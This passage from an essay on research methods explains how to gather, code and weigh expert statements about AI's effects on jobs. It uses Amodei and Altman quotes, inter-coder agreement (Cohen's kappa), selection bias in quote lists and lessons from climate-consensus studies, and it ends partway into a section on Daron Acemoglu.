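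Speakers should also have a chance to correct their entries. The Clark Center published David Autor's note that he had misread a statement in 2017, and researchers collecting quotes could invite similar corrections by sending each speaker the quote and its coding. They should keep the original entry and store any correction beside it, because people who have changed their minds may remember an old remark as milder than it was.

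### Go back to the original words

Quotes often change as journalists repeat them, so each entry needs the original source, its date and the surrounding passage. Dario Amodei's best-known forecast comes from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The reporters paraphrase him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The closest direct quote describes a future in which "20% of people don't have jobs", which the article presents as one very possible scenario. Taken literally, 20% is lower than the share in 2025, when about 40% of American adults had no job. Amodei presumably meant the unemployment rate, but a coder should mark that as an interpretation.

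In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A disrupted job may still exist, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that the jobs would be "eliminated". Other articles dropped "entry-level", including Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*. If a fifth of white-collar jobs were entry-level, a hypothetical figure, half of those would be 10% of all white-collar jobs, so dropping "entry-level" would make the claim five times as large.

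Repetition can also make an old remark look new. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published in November, relies on an interview that the article dates to May. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) appeared three weeks later, and neither its headline nor its summary gives the date of the warning. A coder who used publication dates might record two new warnings that November. Each entry should carry the date the person spoke, and coders should not create a new entry from an article until they have found that date.

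### A coding sheet for four statements

The sheet below covers statements that four prominent people made between April and June 2026. It quotes each speaker's key words, with eight fields below them. A dash means the speaker's words don't provide the information for that field.

The sources are Amodei's own essay (*Policy on the AI Exponential*); a Reuters report on Sam Altman of OpenAI (*OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, Claims Journal, 2026); an eyewitness report on Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase (*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg, 2026); and a New York Times article that quotes the economist Daniel Rock (*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Oman Observer, 2026).

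| | Amodei, June | Altman, May | Dimon, May | Rock, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "significant enduring job loss" | No "jobs apocalypse" | Capitalist society is "very good at recreating jobs" | "I think it's coming" |
| Outcome | Lasting job loss | Catastrophic job loss | Job creation | Unclear |
| Direction | Loss | No catastrophic loss | New jobs appear | – |
| Size | – | – | – | – |
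| Horizon | – | – | – | – |
| Condition | Even if people try to prevent it | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | "decent possibility" | "I don't think" | – | "I think" |
| Forecast or warning | Warning | Forecast | Neither | Forecast |
| Employer | Anthropic | OpenAI | JPMorgan Chase | University of Pennsylvania |

None of the four gave a size or a date, so it would be hard to prove any of them wrong. Amodei's "significant" and Altman's "apocalypse" suggest sizes, but losing 5% of jobs might be significant without being an apocalypse, so the two statements are compatible. A headline writer could still easily present them as opposites.

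Rock's statement has the most empty fields. His full statement was that AI had not yet hit the labor market or radically changed corporate productivity, "but I think it's coming". "It" could mean an effect on jobs, on productivity or on both, and he did not say whether employment would rise or fall. If a coder infers "loss" from the words "job threat" in the article's headline, that guess belongs in a separate column for inferences.

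Dimon's remark is a generalization about capitalism, based on examples such as electricity and the internet. He probably expects the same of AI, but the quoted words do not include a forecast. He added "Not always if that town loses a factory", a qualification that a short quote would omit.

The condition field prevents another common mistake, which is recording a conditional statement as a forecast. On the same stage as Dimon, Amodei said that "if you automate 90% of the job", people will all do the remaining tenth. Without the "if", this becomes a forecast that AI will automate 90% of jobs. Headlines can turn scenarios into forecasts in the same way. The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, gives a single outcome, while the article's summary explains that Anthropic described three levels of disruption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,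 a set of policy proposals that accompanied Amodei's essay, recommends expanded unemployment insurance in a "10% scenario", but recommending a policy for a scenario does not amount to predicting it.

Forecasts and warnings need separate codes because a warning may be meant to prevent what it describes. Amodei writes that he warned about job displacement to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt. If they adapt and the job losses don't happen, a warning coded as a forecast would be counted as an error even though it succeeded.

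The employer field should show where people worked when they spoke. Anton Korinek, for example, was working at the University of Virginia in April, but by July he was on leave and working at Anthropic, as The Next Web noted.

### When speakers change their minds

Each new statement should get its own row rather than replace an earlier one. The table lists the main statements by Amodei and Altman, with each time horizon converted into a calendar date.

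| Speaker | Date | Statement | Latest date it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% (paraphrase) | May 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI "will disrupt" 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2031 |
| Amodei | May 2026 | If AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become far more productive, but AI's speed could cause "big disruption" | – |
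| Amodei | June 2026 | There is a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" | – |
| Altman | June 2025 | "A lot of jobs will go away", but people will keep finding new things to do | – |
| Altman | May 2026 | Fewer entry-level office jobs have gone than he expected; no "jobs apocalypse" | – |

Calendar dates matter because a speaker who repeats "one to five years" every January pushes the deadline back a year each time. Between the first two statements, the end of Amodei's range moved eight months later. His wording also changed from "could wipe out" to "will disrupt", a more certain claim about a milder outcome.

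Rogelberg wrote in May 2026 that both men were admitting they had been wrong. Altman did say that he and his colleagues had been "pretty wrong" about AI's social and economic effects, but Amodei's remarks contain no such admission. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper can raise demand so much that total use grows. This would mean more work for people whose jobs AI makes more productive. But he immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and he argued in a footnote to his June essay that this pace may overwhelm the adjustment Jevons described. The two later statements omit the 50% figure but do not withdraw it.

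The July headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, went further than the economist's own statement. Peter McCrory had written that he and his colleagues did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labor market. His statement describes mid-2026, while Amodei's first forecast runs until May 2030, so both could be right.

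Altman's reversal is smaller than it looks. In 2025 he already expected people to find new work. He later revised his view of how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear, but added that the risk "still may" materialize. In August 2026 he criticized the AI industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. That criticism does not belong in the table as a new forecast because it was about how companies talk about AI.

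A workable rule is to code a speaker's view as "changed" only if the speaker says it changed, or if two of their statements about the same outcome and period conflict. By that rule, Altman changed his mind about speed, but Amodei did not clearly change his. To compare many people at one date, researchers can use each person's latest statement about the outcome and show how old it is.

The sheet can't show why someone's tone changed. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave their chief executives a reason to sound less alarming. Lichtenberg thought that Amodei might have sincerely changed his view, and that talk of a bloodbath might also have become too damaging.

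### How well do two coders agree?

Two people should code the statements independently, so that readers can see how much the coding depends on personal judgment. In an invented example, Priya and Quentin each read the same 100 statements and decide whether each one predicts a net loss of jobs.

| | Quentin: yes | Quentin: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Priya: no | 4 | 86 | 90 |
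| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability when one category dominates, because they can agree simply by giving the usual answer. Priya and Quentin agreed on 90 statements, but they agreed on only four of the 14 that at least one of them answered "yes" for. A third coder who answered "no" every time without reading anything would have agreed with Quentin on 92 statements, more than Priya did.

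Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both coders had handed out the same numbers of yeses and noes at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. The chance that both say yes is 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008.
2. The chance that both say no is 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828.
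3. Expected agreement is 0.008 + 0.828 = 0.836.
4. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Common rules of thumb set the minimum at 0.6 or 0.7, so Priya and Quentin need clearer coding rules. If they had instead agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and disagreed on the other ten, with each saying yes to five of them, their raw agreement would still be 90%, but expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

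Kappa is imprecise when a category is rare. For the table above, its standard error is roughly 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.75. Researchers should publish the whole table and test their coders on a batch with more predictions of job loss.

Coders can also agree and still be wrong. If Priya and Quentin both misread Rock's "it's coming" as a forecast of job losses, kappa goes up. When they disagree, they should discuss the statement, rewrite the rule and test it on new statements, since agreement on statements they have already discussed is weak evidence that the rule works.

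### What language models can and can't code

Language models can code thousands of statements quickly. The simplest task is to find the reasons in a text. Karger and colleagues extracted the reasons from respondents' written explanations and tagged each one, then compared how often each group gave each reason. Extraction has to come first because one paragraph may contain several reasons. If an economist mentions retirement, discouraged workers and new occupations, the paragraph needs three tags.

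Karger and colleagues also used an AI agent with web search to code survey candidates by whether they met requirements such as a doctorate in economics. The first version relied on an older model, and the researchers concede that it may have misjudged some candidates, although they checked a few cases by hand. After the survey, they used an improved version and information collected by people to decide who stayed in the sample.

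Judging someone's position, known as stance detection, is harder. OECD's *AI Leaders Warn of Potential Mass Job Displacement Due to Automation* (2026) is an entry in a public collection of AI news. An AI-generated label classifies it as an "AI hazard" because harm is plausible but has not happened. One article in the entry reports that Altman expects many current jobs to go away but thinks people will still have their best life. The label makes sense in a list of risks, but it would be misleading as stance coding because it would put Altman's mixed view in the same category as a plain warning.

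The statements in this section contain other likely traps for a model:

- **Several speakers.** The 2025 Axios interview also contains Altman's optimism and a prediction by the political strategist Steve Bannon, so a model could assign one man's view to another.
- **Topic mistaken for stance.** Altman's August remarks mention job losses, but only to complain about how much the industry discusses them.
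- **Outside knowledge.** A model that has read about Amodei's 10–20% many times might enter that figure for his June essay, where the size field should stay empty.

Requiring the model to quote the words that support each entry helps with the last problem, because a simple program can check that they appear in the passage. Removing speakers' names would help too, since famous names influence even economists' judgments. Neither step catches every misreading, so people should also code a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

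That sample can correct the totals as well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements predict net job losses. A model finds 90 of them but also wrongly tags 90 of the other 900. It has coded 90% of the statements correctly, yet it reports a share of 18% when the true share is 10%. If the hand-coded sample reveals both error rates, researchers can recover the true share:

True share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

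The correction fixes the total but does not show which 90 of the 180 tagged statements are wrong. It also works only if the sample resembles the rest of the statements, so error rates from short social media posts would be a poor guide to Amodei's essays.

### How existing collections choose their quotes

Pew Research Center's *Key Insights* (2014) is an early public collection of expert remarks on AI, robotics and jobs. It groups the remarks by view and trims many to the length of a tweet. Some speakers appear only under their Twitter handles. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf, for instance, is listed as "@vgcerf", so readers have to look up that he worked for Google. His remark that technology has historically created more jobs than it destroys is about the past, so it would not count as a forecast on the coding sheet. Michael Kende appears at least twice among the optimistic remarks, so a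 count of quotes instead of people would include him more than once.

Elon University's canvassing provides more context. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5* gives each writer's name and employer and prints long passages, which makes it easier to find the conditions attached to a prediction. For example, one prediction of widespread unemployment begins "Without government intervention". The writers also responded to the same invitation, so their answers are easier to compare than remarks from unrelated interviews. But the collection has no "nothing found" entries for people who were invited and did not write.

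Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* follows nine people and records what each predicted, when, and how the prediction stood in February 2026. Few collections revisit predictions this way. Its weakness is that the nine were chosen because they had issued warnings, so the collection could not have shown that most experts are calm.

The nonprofit Gigafact uses software to build PolitiQuote, an index of politicians' statements, from video transcripts. Gigafact advises users to check the video because the transcripts may contain errors. A collection of expert statements on AI could usefully link each quote to its recording, as PolitiQuote does. PolitiQuote also uses an AI system to select highlights, which the collection should not do unless it publishes the selection rule.

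### What quotes offer that surveys don't

Quotes can show when and why someone's opinion changed, whereas a survey records opinions at the time it is taken. The economist Alex Imas told the New York Times that he was fairly skeptical when ChatGPT came out and changed his view in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. A survey from early 2026 would contain only his later view. But Imas was recalling his earlier view, so a remark from 2024 would be better evidence of what he thought then.

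Quotes also cover people whom surveys miss. Very few of the AI company staff whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and chief executives like Amodei and Dimon are even less likely to spend a working day on a questionnaire. Their views matter partly because they decide how their companies use AI, which economists can only forecast. At the May event, Amodei said companies can use AI either to do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources.

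A quote can contain details that no survey designer thought to ask about. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times that she no longer needed college students and recent graduates for basic research, because Anthropic's Claude could do it. She named the task, the tool and the workers affected, so researchers could ask other employers in a survey whether they have stopped hiring for the same work.

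## How can a list of quotes suggest a consensus that does not exist?

A list of genuine quotes can still misrepresent the profession. This happens when journalists and compilers select one view more often than another.

### How 20% becomes 56%

Suppose 200 of 1,000 economists expect AI to cause net job losses. Journalists quote 20 of those 200 (10%) and 16 of the other 800 (2%). In a list of these quotes, 56% of the 36 economists expect net losses, compared with 20% of all 1,000.

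In general, let p be the share of experts who hold a view. Someone who doesn't hold it has a chance q of ending up on the list, and someone who does is k times as likely to. The two groups supply names in proportion to q(1 − p) and kqp, so the expected share of the list that holds the view is

kqp / (kqp + q(1 − p)) = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Because q cancels out, a longer list is no more accurate. With 360 names instead of 36, the share would still be about 56%.

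| True share of experts | Share of the list if k = 2 | If k = 5 | If k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

The formula is easier to use with odds. In the example, the odds that an economist expects losses are 1 to 4 (200 against 800), and multiplying them by k gives the odds on the list, 5 to 4. Biases at different stages multiply, so small ones can combine into a large k. If reporters are twice as likely to call economists who expect losses, those economists are twice as likely to call back, and the compiler's search is 25% more likely to find their remarks, then k is 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5.

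Readers can also work backward from a finished list to estimate how many experts hold a view. Suppose 80% of the people on the list expect job losses, which is odds of 4 to 1. If experts who expect job losses were k times as likely to be listed as other experts, most experts hold that view only if k is below 4. If k is 10, 29% of experts hold it.

### Whom journalists quote on AI

News outlets rarely give prominent coverage to an economist who expects a small change over 25 years. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage of AI leans toward cautionary stories, largely because news there is more negative in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that popular news sites linked AI more closely with danger after ChatGPT's launch and focused more on experts and political leaders. Neither study counted how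 many quotes expressed each opinion, but an editor who wants a cautionary story has a reason to look for a worried expert.

The speakers' jobs can also skew a list of quotes. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it examined from the first three months of 2024 worked in commercial technology. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* describes an older analysis of six British news outlets, in which a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff.

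German newspapers were more balanced. For *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (2026), Lüders, Promies and colleagues coded 1,247 appearances in ten newspapers by people who commented on systems like ChatGPT. Companies and science each supplied 30%. When the researchers counted scientists who depend on technology companies as company voices, the companies' share rose to 34% and science's fell to 26%.

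In the German sample, 83% of people appeared only once, but the other 17% supplied 43% of the appearances, led by Elon Musk with 33 and Sam Altman with 32. Famous experts are quoted more even though, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found, they tend to forecast worse than obscure ones. Earlier research reviewed by Lüders and colleagues found that journalists also value experts who speak concisely, and sometimes choose "opportune witnesses" who support the argument the journalist already wants to make, which can make k very large.

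The compiler's search terms also bias the list. A search for "AI jobs apocalypse" finds people who predict one and people who mock the idea, but it misses an economist who wrote about "a modest decline in participation".

None of these studies measured k for opinions about jobs. Working for a technology company doesn't show what a person thinks about jobs, and Altman and Dario Amodei have said quite different things about employment. Researchers could measure k for these opinions using the Clark Center's named votes. They would count how often the press quotes each panelist on AI and jobs, then divide the average for those who agreed that AI will raise unemployment by the average for everyone else.

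### When a genuine quote is counted wrongly

A compiler who picks speakers fairly can still misread what they said. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) turned a warning into a forecast. According to the column, Amodei says that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will dissolve" within five years. He said in a 2025 interview that the jobs *could* disappear, and wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI "will disrupt" them. The column combined the outcome from the interview with the certainty of the essay.

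The same column groups together claims about different outcomes. Its examples of a "coming labor market apocalypse" include Amodei's remark, a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI will automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and an OpenAI paper that calls for a 32-hour week. Cutting the work week from 40 hours to 32 could spread the same work among more people. AIMultiple, a technology research site, also combines different outcomes in its list of job predictions. It summarizes most of them as estimating that AI may displace or significantly alter millions of jobs, although jobs that AI alters still exist.

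Forecasts can seem to agree because their numbers happen to be similar. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* predicts the loss of 10.4 million jobs. Karger and colleagues' figure of 10 million does not confirm that prediction, because it describes people leaving the labor force by 2050 if AI advances rapidly.

People keep quoting old remarks after events have made them outdated or the speakers have changed their minds. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Forrester points out that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has since grown by 55%. Hinton's deadline passed in 2021, so a list that still presents his remark as a prediction is out of date.

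More recent remarks can become outdated within months. In March 2026, Karger and colleagues cited Altman's 2025 prediction that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear. By late May, as the computer scientist Cal Newport noted, Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. A list that quotes only the earlier prediction would misstate his current view.

A list of quotes can make one source look like many by counting it repeatedly. The New York Times article that the Oman Observer carried in April 2026 also ran in the San Juan Daily Star. Novruz retold it for an Azerbaijani news site in *It may only be a matter of time* (2026), and Semafor quoted from it. The economist Robert Seamans told the Times that the country should be discussing policies for a changing job market, and Wilkins repeated his comment in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About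 AI*. *Economists Said AI Wouldn’t Take Jobs* (2026), published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, is a copy of a post from another website. Together these pages would add half a dozen links to a list, but they rest mainly on one survey and one set of interviews.

### How a 14% scenario became 10 million lost jobs

Press coverage of the survey by Karger and colleagues dropped a key condition. The figure of "around 10 million lost jobs" by 2050 applies only if AI progresses rapidly, which economists gave a 14% chance. The researchers also calculated the figure themselves, and no economist in the survey forecast it.

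The paper made the mistake easier to make, because its abstract gives the 10 million figure and the condition but not the 14%. A reporter who read only the abstract would know that the figure described a scenario, but not that economists thought the scenario unlikely. The summary by Karger and colleagues on the Forecasting Research Institute's blog puts the 14% near the top.

Two trade publications ran the same charts of the survey results under nearly opposite headlines. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* led with the scenario, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) led with what economists expected. The survey supports both headlines, but readers who saw only one would get very different ideas of the results depending on which one they saw.

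Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* kept the unconditional forecast separate from the rapid scenario throughout, but *The Economic Consensus on AI Just Broke*, a post by the email and cloud storage company Beeble, did not keep them separate.

| Report | Message of the headline | Is the condition in the text? | Is the 14% there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman Observer (New York Times) | Economists no longer dismiss the threat | Yes, as "unlikely but plausible" | No |
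| HRD | AI could push out 10 million people | Yes | Yes, near the end |
| InvestmentNews | More growth, but no transformation | Yes | No |
| Morningstar | Neither boom nor bust | Yes | In a chart of the probabilities |
| Semafor | Higher growth and job losses | Briefly | No |
| Wilkins | Economists may have been wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Beeble | The consensus has broken | Yes, but altered | No |

Nearly all of these reports mention the condition somewhere, so the problem is mostly in the headlines, which people share and compilers copy. The Times left out the number, but its description, "unlikely but plausible", is fair for 14%. InvestmentNews reported the 61% probability that economists gave to moderate and rapid progress combined, which doesn't tell readers how unlikely the rapid scenario is.

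Beeble made the most serious change. It reported that experts expect far fewer people to work "if AI continues its current trajectory". Economists gave that scenario a one-in-seven chance, but Beeble's wording presents it as what will happen if nothing changes. Beeble and Particle's *New Evidence Shows AI Boom Cutting Jobs* also both report participation falling to 54%, which was the AI experts' median. The economists' median was 55%. The difference is trivial, but the two sites may have copied the unusual number from the same place, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

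Even careful reports introduced errors. Morningstar described "a surprisingly coherent consensus" in which 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress. In the survey, 61% was the average probability economists gave to such progress, not the share who expected it. The average would be the same whether every economist answered 61%, and so thought such progress more likely than not, or 61% of them were certain of it and the rest were certain of the opposite. HRD attributed the 14% to the median economist, whose actual answer was 10%.

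The headlines about economists admitting error have even less support. Karger and colleagues asked each economist for forecasts once and did not ask whether those forecasts had changed. The Times based its claim of "a subtle change" partly on interviews, including one in which Alex Imas explained how he had become less skeptical. It described economists as starting to take seriously the possibility that AI could disrupt the job market soon. The San Juan Daily Star, which ran the same text as the Oman Observer, added a caption describing economists as "increasingly convinced that it will". MEXC carried a headline that some economists "now admit they got it wrong".

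Economists also had no earlier consensus that AI would not take jobs, though these headlines imply one by reporting an admission of error. In the Clark Center's 2017 poll, more panelists agreed than disagreed that long-term unemployment was likely to rise substantially, assuming fixed institutions and training. Economists have not since reached a consensus that AI will take jobs.

### The claim that economists are not worried

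The same error occurs in reassuring claims about AI and jobs. Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation* asks whether AI is about to put vast numbers of people out of a job and answers that "Most economists would argue the answer is no". But in the Clark Center's 2017 and 2026 polls, only about a quarter of the panel's weighted vote disagreed with the statement on unemployment. Most of the 2026 vote was "uncertain", and Chicago Booth Review concluded that on the big questions "even the experts will have to wait and see".

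The magazine's claim could still be true. "About to" suggests a much shorter period than the ten years in the 2026 poll, and "vast numbers" is more extreme than the poll's "substantial", so many uncertain panelists might well answer no. But supporting the claim would require a poll that asked this question. The article later describes newer economic models in which technology can displace workers and lower wages, and a reader who copied only the sentence about "most economists" would lose that context.

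A compiler could use the same selection method to build a reassuring list as easily as an alarming one. It might quote Altman denying a jobs apocalypse, Jamie Dimon expressing faith in job creation, and the many economists who point out that earlier machines did not cause mass unemployment.

### Counting papers instead of quotes

Researchers have tried to measure scientific agreement on climate change from published texts without choosing the texts by hand. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), Oreskes analyzed 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that a database returned for the phrase "global climate change". She checked whether each accepted that human activity was probably causing most of the recent warming. Three-quarters did, explicitly or implicitly, for example by studying the effects of warming or ways to limit it. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and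 took no position, so none rejected the claim. The social anthropologist Benny Peiser reported finding 34 abstracts that rejected or doubted it in a similar search, but he later withdrew most of that criticism.

Cook and colleagues (2013) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. At least two volunteers rated each of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011.

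| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

The last column is the source of the claim that 97% of climate papers agree. Critics objected that it leaves out two-thirds of the papers. The geologist James Powell replied that authors rarely restate what their field already accepts. Few current geology papers state support for plate tectonics, so treating silence as doubt would make that theory look controversial too.

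Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers, which answers the objection better because it replaces an assumption with data. Authors rated 2,142 papers and classified only 36% as taking no position. Of the others, 97% endorsed human-caused warming. But only 14% of the authors contacted replied, so the ratings may not be representative.

Another dispute was over what the papers endorsed. Legates and colleagues, in *Climate Consensus and "Misinformation"*, counted only 41 abstracts that explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. The other endorsements were implicit or did not say how large the human share was. This is a fair objection to citing the 97% as agreement that humans caused most of the warming. But it doesn't show that scientists disagree, because few abstracts on either side quantified the human share.

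The economist Richard Tol argued that rating errors had inflated the result and that the true figure was about 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. Tol did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming, so this part of the dispute was about how well that support had been measured. Direct surveys of publishing climate scientists also found agreement of 90% or more, which is the best reason to trust the paper counts.

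Researchers studying AI and jobs could copy much of this method: a fixed search, written categories, two raters, and a published count of papers that take no position. Asking authors to check how their papers were coded would also help. But researchers could not assume that papers take no position because the question is settled. That may be why a geologist leaves out plate tectonics, but a labor economist may leave out employment in 2035 because she has no idea what it will be. Suppose a search finds 1,000 papers on AI and employment, of which 100 predict net job losses, 20 predict none and 880 make no prediction. Then 83% of the papers that take a position predict job losses, but only 10% of all the papers do.

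Counting implicit endorsements is also riskier for forecasts. A paper on how to slow warming normally assumes that people cause it, but a paper on how to retrain displaced workers need not predict that AI will displace many. The climate studies mostly concerned the cause of warming that had already been measured, while most of the disputed job losses have not happened and may never happen. A source's age also matters more, since a 2019 forecast about AI may assume systems far weaker than those of 2026.

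### When real agreement is evidence

Even if a good survey found that 90% of economists expected the same outcome, they could all be wrong. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that agreement is good evidence only when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for it. They might instead agree because they share a bias or want to present a united front. He gives three conditions that make knowledge the more likely explanation.

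One of Miller's conditions, social calibration, is that the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Otherwise, they may agree only on the wording. If two economists say "AI will take jobs," but one means displacement and the other means a lasting rise in unemployment, they have not agreed. Karger and colleagues met part of this condition by defining the participation rate exactly, though respondents could still imagine very different versions of rapid progress.

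Experts' agreement should also appear to rest on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. Miller calls this apparent consilience. Research on AI and jobs does not yet offer such evidence. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. A third study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

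His remaining condition is social diversity, because people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share the same bias. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters have different training and employers, so it helps that they gave similar medians for participation in 2050 under rapid progress. But 83% of the economists surveyed were men, and 95% were in Europe or North America.

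These conditions can conflict. Experts who share enough assumptions to be calibrated may also share the mistakes in them. Economists might all be wrong to compare AI with electricity, for example, and then dozens of matching forecasts would amount to only a few independent opinions. Miller's conditions are more convincing if experts share rules for judging evidence but have different theories and interests. It is hard to say in advance which differences matter, and a panel with equal numbers of men and women could still consist entirely of people who learned the same growth model.

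Another objection is that outsiders can't easily apply the test. Someone who can judge whether payroll records, company surveys and tests of AI systems support the same forecast has little need to ask what experts think. Miller requires only that the evidence *appear* to converge, which a newspaper reader can check. But a confident group can create that appearance by citing only the studies that support its view.

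The philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2018), in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, suggests the simpler test of whether the same experts disagree about other things. If they do, their agreement is probably not due to habit or pressure. In 2014 the Clark Center's panel agreed almost unanimously that automation had not reduced American employment in the past, but split the same day over the causes of stagnant wages. Its agreement about the past is therefore worth taking seriously. But that agreement rested on many decades of employment records, and no such records exist for the AI systems of 2035.

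## How can different records be compared with one another and with what happened?

Two answers conflict only if they concern the same outcome, period and conditions. The table gives these details for the main 2026 records of economists' views.

| | Forecasting survey | Clark Center poll | Wall Street Journal survey | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Mostly economists who study AI, growth and technology | Senior professors at elite American universities | Economists on the newspaper's panel | Economists, AI researchers and others willing to sign |
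| Replies | 69 economists | 41 of 45 | 15 or 16 | Over 200 at first, nearly 2,000 within days |
| Outcome | US participation and unemployment rates, among others | "Substantial" rise in unemployment in advanced countries | Net change in jobs | More powerful AI, economic transformation, displacement |
| Horizon | Start of 2030 and of 2050 | Ten years | None | Ten years for AI's power, none for displacement |
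| Condition | None, or a scenario of AI progress | None | None | Transformation follows if AI becomes far more powerful |
| Answer format | Percentiles | Five-point agreement scale, plus confidence | Losses, no net change or growth | Signature |
| Dates | Mid-October 2025 to end of February 2026 | May 2026 | Published June 9, 2026 | Released July 13, 2026 |

The Journal's date comes from the citation for Furman (2026) in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*. The number of replies is uncertain. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar, one of the panelists, counts two votes for growth instead of the three reported elsewhere. The share expecting net losses is therefore either 33% (five of 15) or 31% (five of 16).

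### Which contradictions disappear?

About a third of the Journal's panel expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 9% of the Clark Center's respondents, after weighting, expected a substantial rise in unemployment. Chandar, one of the five Journal panelists who predicted job losses, shows how someone could hold the first view without the second. The Journal's question gave no time horizon, so he thought about the next 50 years or so. He took "net jobs" to mean labor force participation among people of prime working age. He expects participation to fall mainly because AI will make people rich enough to work less, and doesn't think it likely that most people will be unable to find jobs.

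An economist could tell the Journal "no net change", as eight did, and still forecast a clear fall in participation. The median economist in the forecasting survey expected participation to fall to 58.3% by 2050, but most of that fall has causes other than AI, such as aging. Chandar answered the Journal as if everything except AI would stay the same, and warns that his answer "isn't really a prediction" for that reason. An unconditional forecast has to allow for wars, elections and new laws. He also suspects that "no net change" meant a very small or very uncertain change.

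The unalarming forecasts and the July statement are also compatible. The typical economist in the forecasting survey gave a 10% chance that participation would be below 50% in 2050. Someone who expects 58% can still consider that risk serious enough to sign the statement.

Experts can also disagree when they are asked the same question. Karger and colleagues gave every economist the same outcome, date and scenario, but the middle half of the best guesses for 2050 under rapid AI progress still ranged from 50% to 60%. With today's population, that gap is about 27 million people. The Journal's panel also seems to have disagreed about more than the meaning of "net jobs". According to Chandar, the five who expected losses were the same five who thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them. The question gave no time horizon, however, so some of this pattern could have arisen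 because those five were all thinking further ahead.

A better way to link different kinds of record is to ask the same people to choose a statement and give a numerical forecast. Karger and colleagues had respondents choose which of three statements about employment in 2050 came closest to their view, ranging from "minimal net change" to persistent structural change. Matching each person's choice with their participation forecast would show what level of participation people expected when they chose "minimal net change".

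### What does Daron Acemoglu expect?

Acemoglu appears in three of the four records, and he also gave an interview the day after the statement came out.

| Date | Where | Answer |
|---|---|---|
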